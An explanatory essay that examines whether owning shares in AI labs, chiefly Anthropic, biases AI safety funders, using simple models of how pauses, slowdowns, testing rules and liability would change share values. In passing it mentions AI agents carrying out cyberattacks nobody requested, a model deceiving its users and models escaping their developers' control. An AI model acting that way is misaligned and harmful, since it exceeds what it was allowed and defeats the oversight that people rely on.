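# Does Owning Shares in AI Labs Push Safety Funders Toward or Away from Safety?

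## AI safety funders who own shares in AI labs

Much of the money for AI safety, meaning work to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced AI, comes from people who have owned shares in the companies building it. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, both invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees have promised to give away large parts of their holdings, and some of that money may also go to AI safety. Here, an AI lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Lab equity means shares in an AI lab, or rights to shares, and a funder is any person or body that gives money to reduce the risks from advanced AI.

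Owning shares in an AI lab can make some safety grants more expensive for a funder. Imagine a foundation that holds $5 billion in Anthropic shares and little else. An advocacy group asks it for $10 million to campaign for a pause, in which every lab would stop developing more capable models. If the grant would raise the chance of a pause by one percentage point, and a pause would halve the share price, the foundation would expect to lose $25 million of future giving (one percent of $2.5 billion) on top of the $10 million grant. The campaign would cost it three and a half times what it would cost a foundation with $5 billion in the bank. These numbers are invented and leave out whatever the foundation would gain if the pause prevented a catastrophe, but an extra cost of this kind could plausibly change its decision.

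### What it means to hold equity

A share is part ownership of a company. It normally carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Its price depends on the profits buyers expect in the years ahead, and an AI lab's profits depend on the models it will be able, and allowed, to build and sell.

Companies can separate claims on profits from voting rights, as Anthropic has done. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic stock with a full claim on profits but no vote on general matters, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The claim on profits is what matters for a funder's incentives, because a foundation with non-voting shares gains and loses as much from the share price as one with voting shares.

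Funders hold shares through several legal structures. A private foundation is a charity, usually endowed by one family, that owns investments and makes grants from them. US law requires it to distribute roughly 5 percent of its assets each year. When its shares rise, the foundation can give more, but nobody in the family gets richer. A donor-advised fund is an account at a US public charity. The donor contributes cash or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that these accounts have no annual payout requirement. Money can therefore stay in them for years, and if the charity keeps the donated shares instead of selling them, the account's value still follows the share price.

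Employees of a young company usually receive part of their pay as shares, which become theirs over years of service. A pledge is a promise to give some of those shares away. It may be legally binding or only a public statement of intent, and the employee still owns the shares until they are transferred.

A lockup bars existing shareholders from selling for a period after a stock market listing, so that a rush of sales does not sink the price. Most holders of Anthropic stock have a lockup of up to 180 days, which could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The co-founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, though they may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot even donate most of their shares before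 spring. So for now, holders who would rather have cash have to keep their shares.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded the philanthropic organization Good Ventures. They are also the main funders of Open Philanthropy, according to its *Dustin Moskovitz* profile. Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in AI safety, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times report of 19 November 2026, which Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The newspaper valued the stake at "billions of dollars", and the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

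A more exact figure, $7.7 billion, comes from a social media post of 14 September by kevinnbass (2026), a critic of Anthropic. According to the post, the Good Ventures Foundation holds the stake, which was worth $500 million early in 2025, had passed $7.7 billion some 16 months later and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. This can't be confirmed from the foundation's tax filings, because the latest in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* records covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. That filing gives net assets of $7.76 billion, which is close to the figure in the post but is not evidence for it, since it is what the foundation owned before any transfer in 2025. If the foundation kept all of those assets and added $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, the shares would make up just under half of the total, not most of it.

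The claimed growth is believable. According to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), investors who bought in March 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, now hold shares worth roughly 15 times what they paid. The same multiple would turn $500 million into $7.5 billion. That is in the right range for late November, but the post's figure looks high for September, when Anthropic's private price was well below the listing price. The calculation also depends on the $500 million starting value, which comes from the same post. The record supports little more than the claim that the shares are worth several billion dollars and are held in a nonprofit that may be Good Ventures.

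Less is public about Tallinn. He led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, an early funding round, in May 2021 and is a non-voting observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay on the money behind AI safety. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes AI safety grants. The essay doesn't give the size of his stake, and the size of the round is a poor guide to it because a lead investor puts in only part of the money and may since have sold or given away some of the shares.

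The holdings of Anthropic's co-founders are much easier to establish, because the company had to disclose them before it listed. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that each of the seven has about 240 million shares. At the listing price of $83, their combined shares are worth about $139 billion. They have said that they will give away 80 percent, which is the $112 billion that Pollard reports. A month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gave a figure nearly a third lower, based on the latest private price. But Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that do not legally bind the founders, who have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

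About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, Canelakes reports. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the employees' own pledges were worth $23 billion and the match $53 billion. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reports that it appeared as a non-cash expense in figures the company showed to prospective investors. The match also multiplies charities' exposure to the share price, so when the price falls by $10, they lose $40 for every share a longer-serving employee has pledged.

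The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced in October, has 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price. If so, and if the board added the full 2 percent, a 50 percent rise in the share price to $124.50 would more than double the money for charity, from about $70 billion to about $148 billion.

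It is unclear whether this fund will act as an AI safety funder. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, which gives helping workers displaced by AI as its leading example of how the fund could be used, and keeps safety research inside the company. Anthropic has also ruled out spending the fund's equity on lobbying or political giving, so the fund could not pay for lobbying for a pause even if its managers supported one.

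The comparable shareholder at OpenAI is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. After the October 2025 restructuring, it held about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion.

### How a stake could act on a funder

Most obviously, shares could influence funders by giving them a financial stake in an outcome, which they then take into account. Companies often pay directors in shares for this reason. *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of how it governs itself, says this "helps to align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders". Anthropic evidently thinks the effect is strong enough to guard against. The trust can elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its trustees as "financially disinterested". Shares can presumably align a donor with stockholders too, but how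 strongly depends on how the shares are held. A co-founder with a revocable pledge can still keep the gains, but Moskovitz and Tuna have given theirs up, which leaves only the nonprofit's interest in the size of its own budget.

An interest can bias a person's judgement without any calculation on their part, and they may not notice it. A grantmaker who would never turn down a campaign to protect the endowment may still find its arguments a little thin and its leaders a little naive. This makes bias hard to see from outside. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI, which scores labs on their safety practices and has Tallinn as its main funder, ranks Anthropic first and has also marked it down three times. Either an honest assessor or a slightly lenient one could have produced that record. The essay therefore treats the arrangement itself as the problem, as is done in medicine when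 a drug company's investor pays the institute that evaluates the drug. This is called a conflict of interest, a situation in which a private interest could distort a judgement that should serve another purpose, and in medicine it must be disclosed whatever the evaluation finds.

Funders who own shares in a lab are often also loyal to the company and its people, but that loyalty is separate from their financial stake. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there has influenced grants. Selling every share would not end ties like these, so it would be wrong to attribute their effects to equity. A funder can also keep the shares after the ties break. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a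 bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, and Moskovitz, a former observer on Anthropic's board, told the Times that the company and its rivals should slow down.

Owning shares in AI labs can favour safety by giving funders a larger budget. Good Ventures made $377 million in charitable payments in the year to June 2024, 4.9 percent of its net assets. At that rate, a stake of $500 million would support about $24 million of grants a year, and a stake of $7.7 billion about $375 million. A funder is free to spend the extra money on measures that hurt the lab. Some investors hold such shares so that they will have more money if AI advances fast, a strategy called mission hedging.

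In kevinnbass's view, the bigger budget is a trap because the groups that depend on it need Anthropic to do well. The post's main example is METR, an organisation that tests labs' models. The example is weak because, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports, METR deliberately spread its funding across donors outside the usual network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. The worry applies better to grantees with one big funder whose wealth depends on one company's share price.

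### The same money in cash or an index

Judging whether equity pushes a funder toward or away from safety requires a comparison. Comparing shareholders with other donors would mislead, because the two groups differed before anyone bought a share. Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic to promote safety. People with that motive may favour particular safety measures whatever they own, and the difference between the groups would then be a selection effect, caused by who chose to invest rather than by owning shares. From here on, the comparison is therefore between a funder who holds lab equity and the same funder, with the same beliefs and friends, holding the same sum today in cash or in a broad index fund, which owns a small piece of every large listed company.

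For the budget argument, comparing the shares with "the same sum today" means that past growth doesn't favor keeping them. A foundation that sold its Anthropic shares tomorrow would keep everything they had gained so far. That gain is a reason to be glad it bought them, but it funds the same grants whether the foundation now holds shares or cash. The two differ only in future growth and the risk of a fall.

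Cash removes a funder's financial stake in AI more completely than an index fund does. Index funds include chipmakers and large technology companies, and two of those companies own a good deal of Anthropic. By Zinner's account, Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent after the listing. An index investor would therefore also lose something in a pause, though far less per dollar than a foundation with everything in one lab. Most holders of Anthropic stock can't move into cash or an index fund until the lockups end in 2027. After that, funders who still have the shares will have chosen to keep them instead of holding cash.

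## How different safety measures change what a share is worth

A funder who owns Anthropic shares would lose money in a pause, but some other safety measures would make the shares more valuable. For the rest, the effect depends on what happens to Anthropic's rivals.

### A simple model of a lab's value

Let M be the value today of all the AI industry's future profits, and let m be the fraction of them that one lab will earn. The lab is then worth V = m × M. A safety measure can change M, for example by making every lab's models more expensive to build. It can also change m, by helping or hurting this lab more than the others.

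If a measure cuts M by a fraction c, only (1 − c) × M is left to divide, so V rises only if m grows by more than c/(1 − c). A measure that costs the industry 10 percent of its profits benefits the lab's shareholders only if the lab's part grows by more than 11 percent, and one that costs half benefits them only if the lab's part more than doubles. The table uses invented numbers to apply this to a lab that starts with 30 percent of the industry's profits.

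| Measure | Cut in M | m afterwards | m needed to break even | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | 10% | 35% | 33.3% | +5% |
| Slowdown | 20% | 36% | 37.5% | −4% |
| Pause | 40% | 30% | 50% | −40% |

The lab gets a larger part of the profits under the slowdown than under the testing rule, but its shareholders still lose because total profits are smaller. The pause does not change m, so shareholders bear the full cut in profits.

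Because the labs' parts add up to 100 percent, a measure that shrinks M can't benefit all of them. Someone who owned every lab in proportion to its value would lose 10 percent from the testing rule, while someone who owned only the lab in the table would gain 5 percent. Swapping one lab's shares for a broad fund therefore reduces the loss from a pause, but it can turn a gain from a testing rule into a small loss.

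A lab can also gain only so much at its rivals' expense. A lab with 30 percent of the profits loses from any measure that cuts M by more than 70 percent, even if every rival goes out of business. For a lab with 80 percent, the limit is a cut of 20 percent. A lab that dominates the industry can take little profit from rivals, so its interests are close to those of the industry as a whole.

Nobody knows how much a real pause would cut M, but we can make a rough estimate. If investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year, delaying all of the industry's profits by one year cuts M by about 9 percent. A cut of 40 percent would take a delay of more than five years. A short pause could cut M by less than 9 percent, because labs would keep selling their existing models and spend less on training new ones. The cut would be larger if investors thought the pause was likely to become permanent.

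The model leaves out the chance that a catastrophe makes the shares worthless, which gives shareholders a reason of their own to want safety.

### Which measures help and which hurt

The next table gives the likely direction of each effect. These are judgements about how the measures would work, not measurements of share prices.

| Safety measure | Industry's profits (M) | One lab's part (m) | Effect on that lab's shares |
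|---|---|---|---|
| Research that makes products reliable | Up | Up if the lab uses it first | Rise |
| Security against theft of models | Small cost, but fewer losses from theft | Steady or up | Usually rise |
| Testing and audit rules | Slightly down | Up for labs that already test thoroughly, down for others | Depends on who leads |
| Federal law that overrides state law | Up if the federal rules are lighter | Usually steady | Usually rise |
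| Liability for harm | Down | Up for careful labs, down for careless ones | Usually fall |
| Slowdown for all labs | Usually down | Depends on the design | Depends on who leads |
| Pause by one lab | Little change | Down for the lab that pauses | Fall |
| Pause by all labs | Down sharply | Steady, or up for labs that catch up | Fall for the leader |
| Ban on superintelligence | Down, perhaps by more than half | Little change | Fall |

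Reliability research is the safety work that most clearly raises the value of a lab's shares. Customers will pay more for a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, and the lab saves money when an outside funder pays for the research. A funder that owns shares in the lab therefore has no financial reason to hold back. Other safety research can lower the value of those shares. A study showing that a lab's best model deceives its users, for example, might lead to a recall or a new law, and shareholders would lose money.

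Protecting models from theft also protects profits, because a thief who copies a model can sell access to it without having paid to train it. The interests of shareholders and the public diverge only at high levels of security, where the precautions slow down the lab's own researchers.

Liability usually lowers a lab's value because the lab has to pay for harm its products cause to other people. The largest lab presumably faces the most claims because it has the most customers. But it could survive a court judgment that would bankrupt a small competitor, and a careful lab might gain customers from a careless one. These advantages would have to be large to outweigh the payments.

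A pause by one lab is bad for its shareholders, since customers can move to a rival. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole industry. Many of them presumably own lab equity, so the statement is weak evidence that shareholders can support measures that might cost them money. It is weak because they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Anthropic did delay training its next model on its own in November, but only by weeks.

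If every lab pauses, the leader loses because M falls and m has little room to grow. A weaker lab might do better if the pause forbids models more capable than today's best, because it could use the time to catch up. If a lab with 5 percent of the industry's profits raised its part to 10 percent, its value would rise by 20 percent even with M down by 40 percent. So a funder who owned shares in that lab could gain from a pause that cost a holder of Anthropic shares a great deal.

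A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would cost shareholders whatever part of the share price depends on building it. That part may be large. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic, before its listing, was boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market, which is all the spending a company could conceivably compete for. A lab probably couldn't win much of that spending without models that do a large share of the world's work. A ban might still permit models that did much of that work, so its cost to shareholders would depend on which models lawmakers banned.

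### Why a company may want a rule that costs it money

Companies can profit from rules that raise their own costs, as long as the rules raise their rivals' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, shows how this works in a market with one large firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less at any given price, so the large firm can charge more without losing customers. The large firm gains if the price it can charge at its original level of sales rises by more than its cost per unit does. For example, if a rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and lets it charge $3 more, it makes an extra $2 on every unit.

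Salop and Scheffman pointed out that raising rivals' costs has two advantages over selling below cost to drive them out. The firm gains at once instead of losing money first and hoping to earn it back, and the strategy works even if the rivals stay in the market. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which can shut out competitors while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing.

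Testing rules for AI could easily have this effect, because much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on a company's size. A testing team that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a lab with sales of $50 billion, but 10 percent at a lab with sales of $500 million. Lawmakers can reverse the effect by exempting small developers. The effect also weakens if more capable models must pass harder tests, because the leading lab then pays the most for each round of tests.

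*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is about the politics of such rules. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because they had no legal competition that day. Yandle argued that regulation lasts when some supporters give politicians a moral reason for it and others have a financial reason to keep it in place.

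Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers both want the police to close the liquor stores, but only the Baptists also want them to search for illegal alcohol. A funder who fears an AI catastrophe and owns shares in the leading lab has the motives of both groups. A grant for a campaign in favour of testing rules would serve both motives, which conflict only over the details of a law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

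A draft law that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in 2026 contains such details. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its most capable models. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

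Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The federal law would also override some state AI laws.

In the model, nearly all of this is good for Anthropic's shareholders. Evaluations would cost a large lab little relative to its sales. Overriding state laws would raise M because labs would avoid the stricter state laws and the expense of complying with several sets of rules. The limit on blocking models would make the government less likely to stop a lab from selling its best product, which matters most to the labs with the most capable models.

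Safety advocates objected to the same provisions. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and reads it as a victory for Anthropic's business interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less harsh, writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But he thinks it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

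The draft doesn't prove that Anthropic put its shareholders first. A company spokesperson said it reflected proposals Anthropic had openly advocated since June and called them "sensible policies". Overriding state law is also a common idea in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years, which a safety group also criticised. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise its bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

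The bill shows why a funder needs to know more about a grant than that it supports "AI safety legislation". A foundation with most of its money in Anthropic shares would gain financially from the provisions that safety advocates disliked most, while one with the same sum in cash would have no financial stake and could judge the bill solely by whether it made people safer.

### Amodei's call for labs to slow down together

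A slowdown is the hardest measure to classify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

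Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other labs. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that training would continue, so the plan would slow AI development rather than pause it.

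Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, attacked such proposals the same weekend. *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic* (Griffing, 2026) reproduces his post on X, which calls it "self-serving" for executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other large companies to talk of slowing down. Burry argued that language models are not AI, so there is nothing to slow. He also wrote that "Competition is coming up fast, slowing benefits incumbents." He said that companies about to go public need hype, and that calling a product dangerously good is hype. He added that the talk gives them cover for slowing growth at a time when their listings looked likely to be postponed.

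The last of these no longer holds for Anthropic, which listed about two months later. The second is the one that matters for shareholders, and the model helps to show when it is right. Suppose that rivals are catching up, and investors expect the leader's share of the industry's profits to fall from 30 percent to 24 percent. A slowdown that kept it at 30 percent would raise m by a quarter compared with what investors expected, exactly offsetting a 20 percent cut in M. If the slowdown reduced M by less than 20 percent, the leader's shareholders would gain.

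Amodei came close to conceding part of this when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. But keeping an advantage isn't enough for shareholders to gain. If m stays where investors expected, V falls by the full cut in M. Burry's argument holds only if the slowdown protects the leader from rivals who would otherwise have overtaken it or taken many of its customers.

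A slowdown could also raise M, which would benefit every lab. Labs spend heavily competing to build the best model, and an agreement to compete less would save some of that money. For example, if the industry now expects revenues of $300 billion and costs of $200 billion, its expected profit is $100 billion. A slowdown that cut revenues by 10 percent and costs by 20 percent would raise that profit to $110 billion. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making such agreements. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

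The idea that a slowdown would save all the labs money also fits how Amodei's competitors reacted. According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, although Anthropic was winning the race. They would have had good reason to object if a slowdown mainly protected Anthropic's lead. They may have wanted a rest from the race, shared Amodei's fears, or thought that agreeing was harmless because no slowdown would follow.

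Leicht suggests another way for the industry to gain in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). If AI advances too quickly, frightened politicians may respond with something close to nationalisation, and a moderate slowdown might prevent that. To use made-up figures again, a 30 percent chance of a crackdown that would destroy 80 percent of M lowers the expected value of M by 24 percent. A slowdown that reduced M by 15 percent but cut the chance of a crackdown to 5 percent would leave shareholders about 7 percent better off. This reasoning could appeal even to a shareholder with no interest in safety.

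Burry's point about hype applies only to calls for a slowdown, not to an actual slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already raised the idea in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. The company said a slowdown might benefit the world if global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are. If they are right, shareholders could gain from the warnings without losing anything, because the conditions for an actual slowdown are so hard to meet. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

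Defenders of Anthropic can reply that strict rules would bind Anthropic too, but it could still gain from them. In Salop and Scheffman's account, the large firm also pays the higher costs and gains because its rivals pay more. Defenders can also note that Anthropic's registration statement lists its safety advocacy among the risks to its business. The listing means that Anthropic's lawyers thought the advocacy could hurt profits, but not that they expected it to, since companies list many risks in such filings because investors can sue over any left out.

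Anthropic's actions are better evidence. In a reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei listed decisions from the past year that he considers costly to the company but good for safety. They include supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, putting strong biological safeguards on its models, delaying the release of its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but he thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

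Some measures on Amodei's list cost Anthropic less than others, though. He included the company's support for export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Because Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, these controls raise its rivals' costs and may well increase m. Refusing Chinese customers, by contrast, gives up sales that a rival could win. Calvin lists evidence on the other side, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Commitments to slow down alone cost shareholders the most. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

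Whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends heavily on its design. Leicht distinguishes three kinds, and each would treat the leader differently:

- Input limits restrict the resources that go into developing new models, especially computing power. A fixed cap binds the largest labs first and lets smaller ones catch up, which lowers the leader's m. Requiring every lab to cut by the same percentage would do more to preserve the current order. Labs could also use the freed computing power to serve customers, which would offset part of the loss. Leicht warns that such limits look easy to game.
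- Safety gates require a lab to meet a safety standard before it develops more capable models. They favour a lab that is good at safety work and can pass early. If the standard depends on research that nobody has done yet, the leader reaches the gate first and has to wait there while its rivals close the gap.
- Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress in a given period. If they apply to every lab, they tend to keep the leader ahead. If they apply only to the most capable models, followers can move faster than the leader until they draw level.

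The second step of Amodei's plan would bind only labs in democratic countries, so Chinese labs could gain ground until the third step succeeded. That would hurt Anthropic's shareholders unless the existing lead over them was large enough to make up for the lost ground. A funder with Anthropic shares would therefore have a financial reason to favor a safety gate that Anthropic could pass, rather than a fixed cap on computing power, even if the cap would reduce the danger more.

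## Whether fear of catastrophe makes shareholders careful

If AI kills everyone or takes control of the world away from people, shares in AI labs will be worthless, so their owners seem to have a strong reason to prevent it. The share price depends on profits that are years away, so shareholders need the world to last. Each of Anthropic's co-founders holds about $20 billion of its stock, and so would lose more money if humanity died out than almost anyone who campaigns for a pause.

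They also know about the danger. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Many researchers give similar odds, and some give much higher ones (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

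### Extinction would make cash worthless too

Suppose a funder puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and is considering a safety measure that would lower it to 9 percent. Let V be the value of the funder's shares if humanity survives, and let k be the fraction of that value the measure would cost. The expected value of the shares is 0.90 × V without the measure and 0.91 × (1 − k) × V with it. The two are equal when k is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 percent. If the measure costs shareholders more than that, it lowers the expected value of their shares even though it makes humanity more likely to survive.

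A larger reduction in risk justifies a larger cost to shareholders, but not one as large as the cost of a long pause. Eliminating a 10 percent risk of extinction would be worth at most 10 percent of the share price. If a one-year delay costs shareholders about 9 percent, it would have to cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent for them to break even. They could break even on a pause that cost 40 percent only if the risk was at least 40 percent to begin with.

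If the funder held the same sum in cash, the measure that cuts the risk from 10 to 9 percent would raise the expected value of the cash by the same 1.1 percent, because extinction makes cash worthless too. But the measure also has a cost that lowers the value of the shares and not the cash. On money alone, then, a cash holder has more reason to support the measure, and the difference equals that cost. The wish to stay alive doesn't change this, because cash holders want to live as much as shareholders do.

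For the same reason, Anthropic's high share price doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely. Extinction would make their other investments worthless too. Someone who believed Amodei's 25 percent could still sensibly have paid $83 a share if they expected the shares to return more than other investments should humanity survive. Investors could instead spend their money before a catastrophe, but shareholders can also sell and spend the proceeds once they are free to do so.

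Some catastrophes might even benefit shareholders. If a lab's models took over most of the economy while still obeying the lab, its owners could become extremely rich as other people lost their livelihoods and political power. Someone holding cash would have more to fear from that outcome than a shareholder would. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors AI could concentrate power and wealth.

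### Accidents that ruin only the lab

Shares give their owners an extra reason for caution when a disaster could bankrupt the lab without destroying the rest of the world. For example, criminals might use a lab's model to shut down several cities' power grids, and the lawsuits and lost customers might then bankrupt the lab. Its shareholders would lose money that they would have kept if they had held cash instead.

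If a measure lowers the chance of such an accident from 5 to 4 percent, the shareholder breaks even when it costs about 1.04 percent of the shares' value (0.01/0.96). That is close to the figure for extinction, but here a cash holder gains no money from the measure. For a foundation with $5 billion in Anthropic shares, the measure would be worth about $50 million if it didn't reduce the lab's profits. A $10 million grant that achieved this would return five times its cost.

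Shareholders can also have a financial reason to make rival labs safer. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a terrible accident and governments respond with rules that cut every lab's value by 60 percent. The expected value of a careful lab's shares is then 94 percent of what it would be without this risk. Halving the chance of the accident raises that to 97 percent, so the lab's shareholders gain from any measure that achieves this and costs them less than about 3.1 percent of their shares' value.

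The table covers two versions of each measure, one costing 0.5 percent of the shares' value and the other 2 percent, and shows how each would change a funder's expected wealth.

| What the measure does | Shares, if it costs 0.5% | Shares, if it costs 2% | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% | +0.6% | −0.9% | +1.1% |
| Cuts the chance of the lab's ruin from 5% to 4% | +0.5% | −1.0% | 0 |
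| Cuts the chance of a rival's accident and a crackdown from 10% to 5% | +2.7% | +1.1% | 0 |

The crackdown case depends on governments punishing every lab. If they punished only the rival, its customers might move to the careful lab, whose shareholders would then gain from the accident. Holding a broad index fund would have an effect somewhere between holding lab shares and holding cash.

One measure often reduces several of these risks. Better containment, for instance, could prevent both a bankrupting cyberattack and a model's permanent escape. This gives shareholders a financial reason to support some work that also makes extinction less likely. Their shares give them no extra reason to support work that matters only for extinction, such as research on whether a superintelligence would keep the goals its developers gave it.

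### Harm larger than the company

These calculations include only shareholders' losses, which limited liability caps at the value of their shares. If a lab can't pay everyone it has harmed, the victims generally can't collect the rest from its owners.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how much care people take when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 claim like a $30,000 claim, because they can't pay more than they have. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that much care, L the harm an accident would do and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L. But if the injurer must pay for any accident, has assets worth less than L and cares only about average results, they will minimise x + p(x) × y and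 so take too little care.

If a lab worth $1.5 trillion caused an accident that did $15 trillion of harm, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss. A measure that made the accident one percentage point less likely would save the world $150 billion on average, but the shareholders only $15 billion. If the measure cost the lab $20 billion, the shareholders would be better off without it, even though its benefits would be more than seven times its cost. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue the lab.

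Companies may also take on projects they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than its $100 million. In Shavell's model, injurers with more assets take more care, and those with very few take none. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have more reason for caution at a valuation of $1.5 trillion than they had when the company was small, and more than the owners of a lab close to bankruptcy. The model is about individuals, but Shavell (2005) expects many conclusions of a later, similar model to hold for firms.

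The problem is less severe if courts make companies pay only when they were careless, because a company can avoid the whole claim by taking proper care. Another remedy is to require companies to insure against all the harm they might do. The insurer then charges for the full risk, and charges careful companies less if it can see how careful they are. If it can't, Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful, because they no longer risk losing their own assets.

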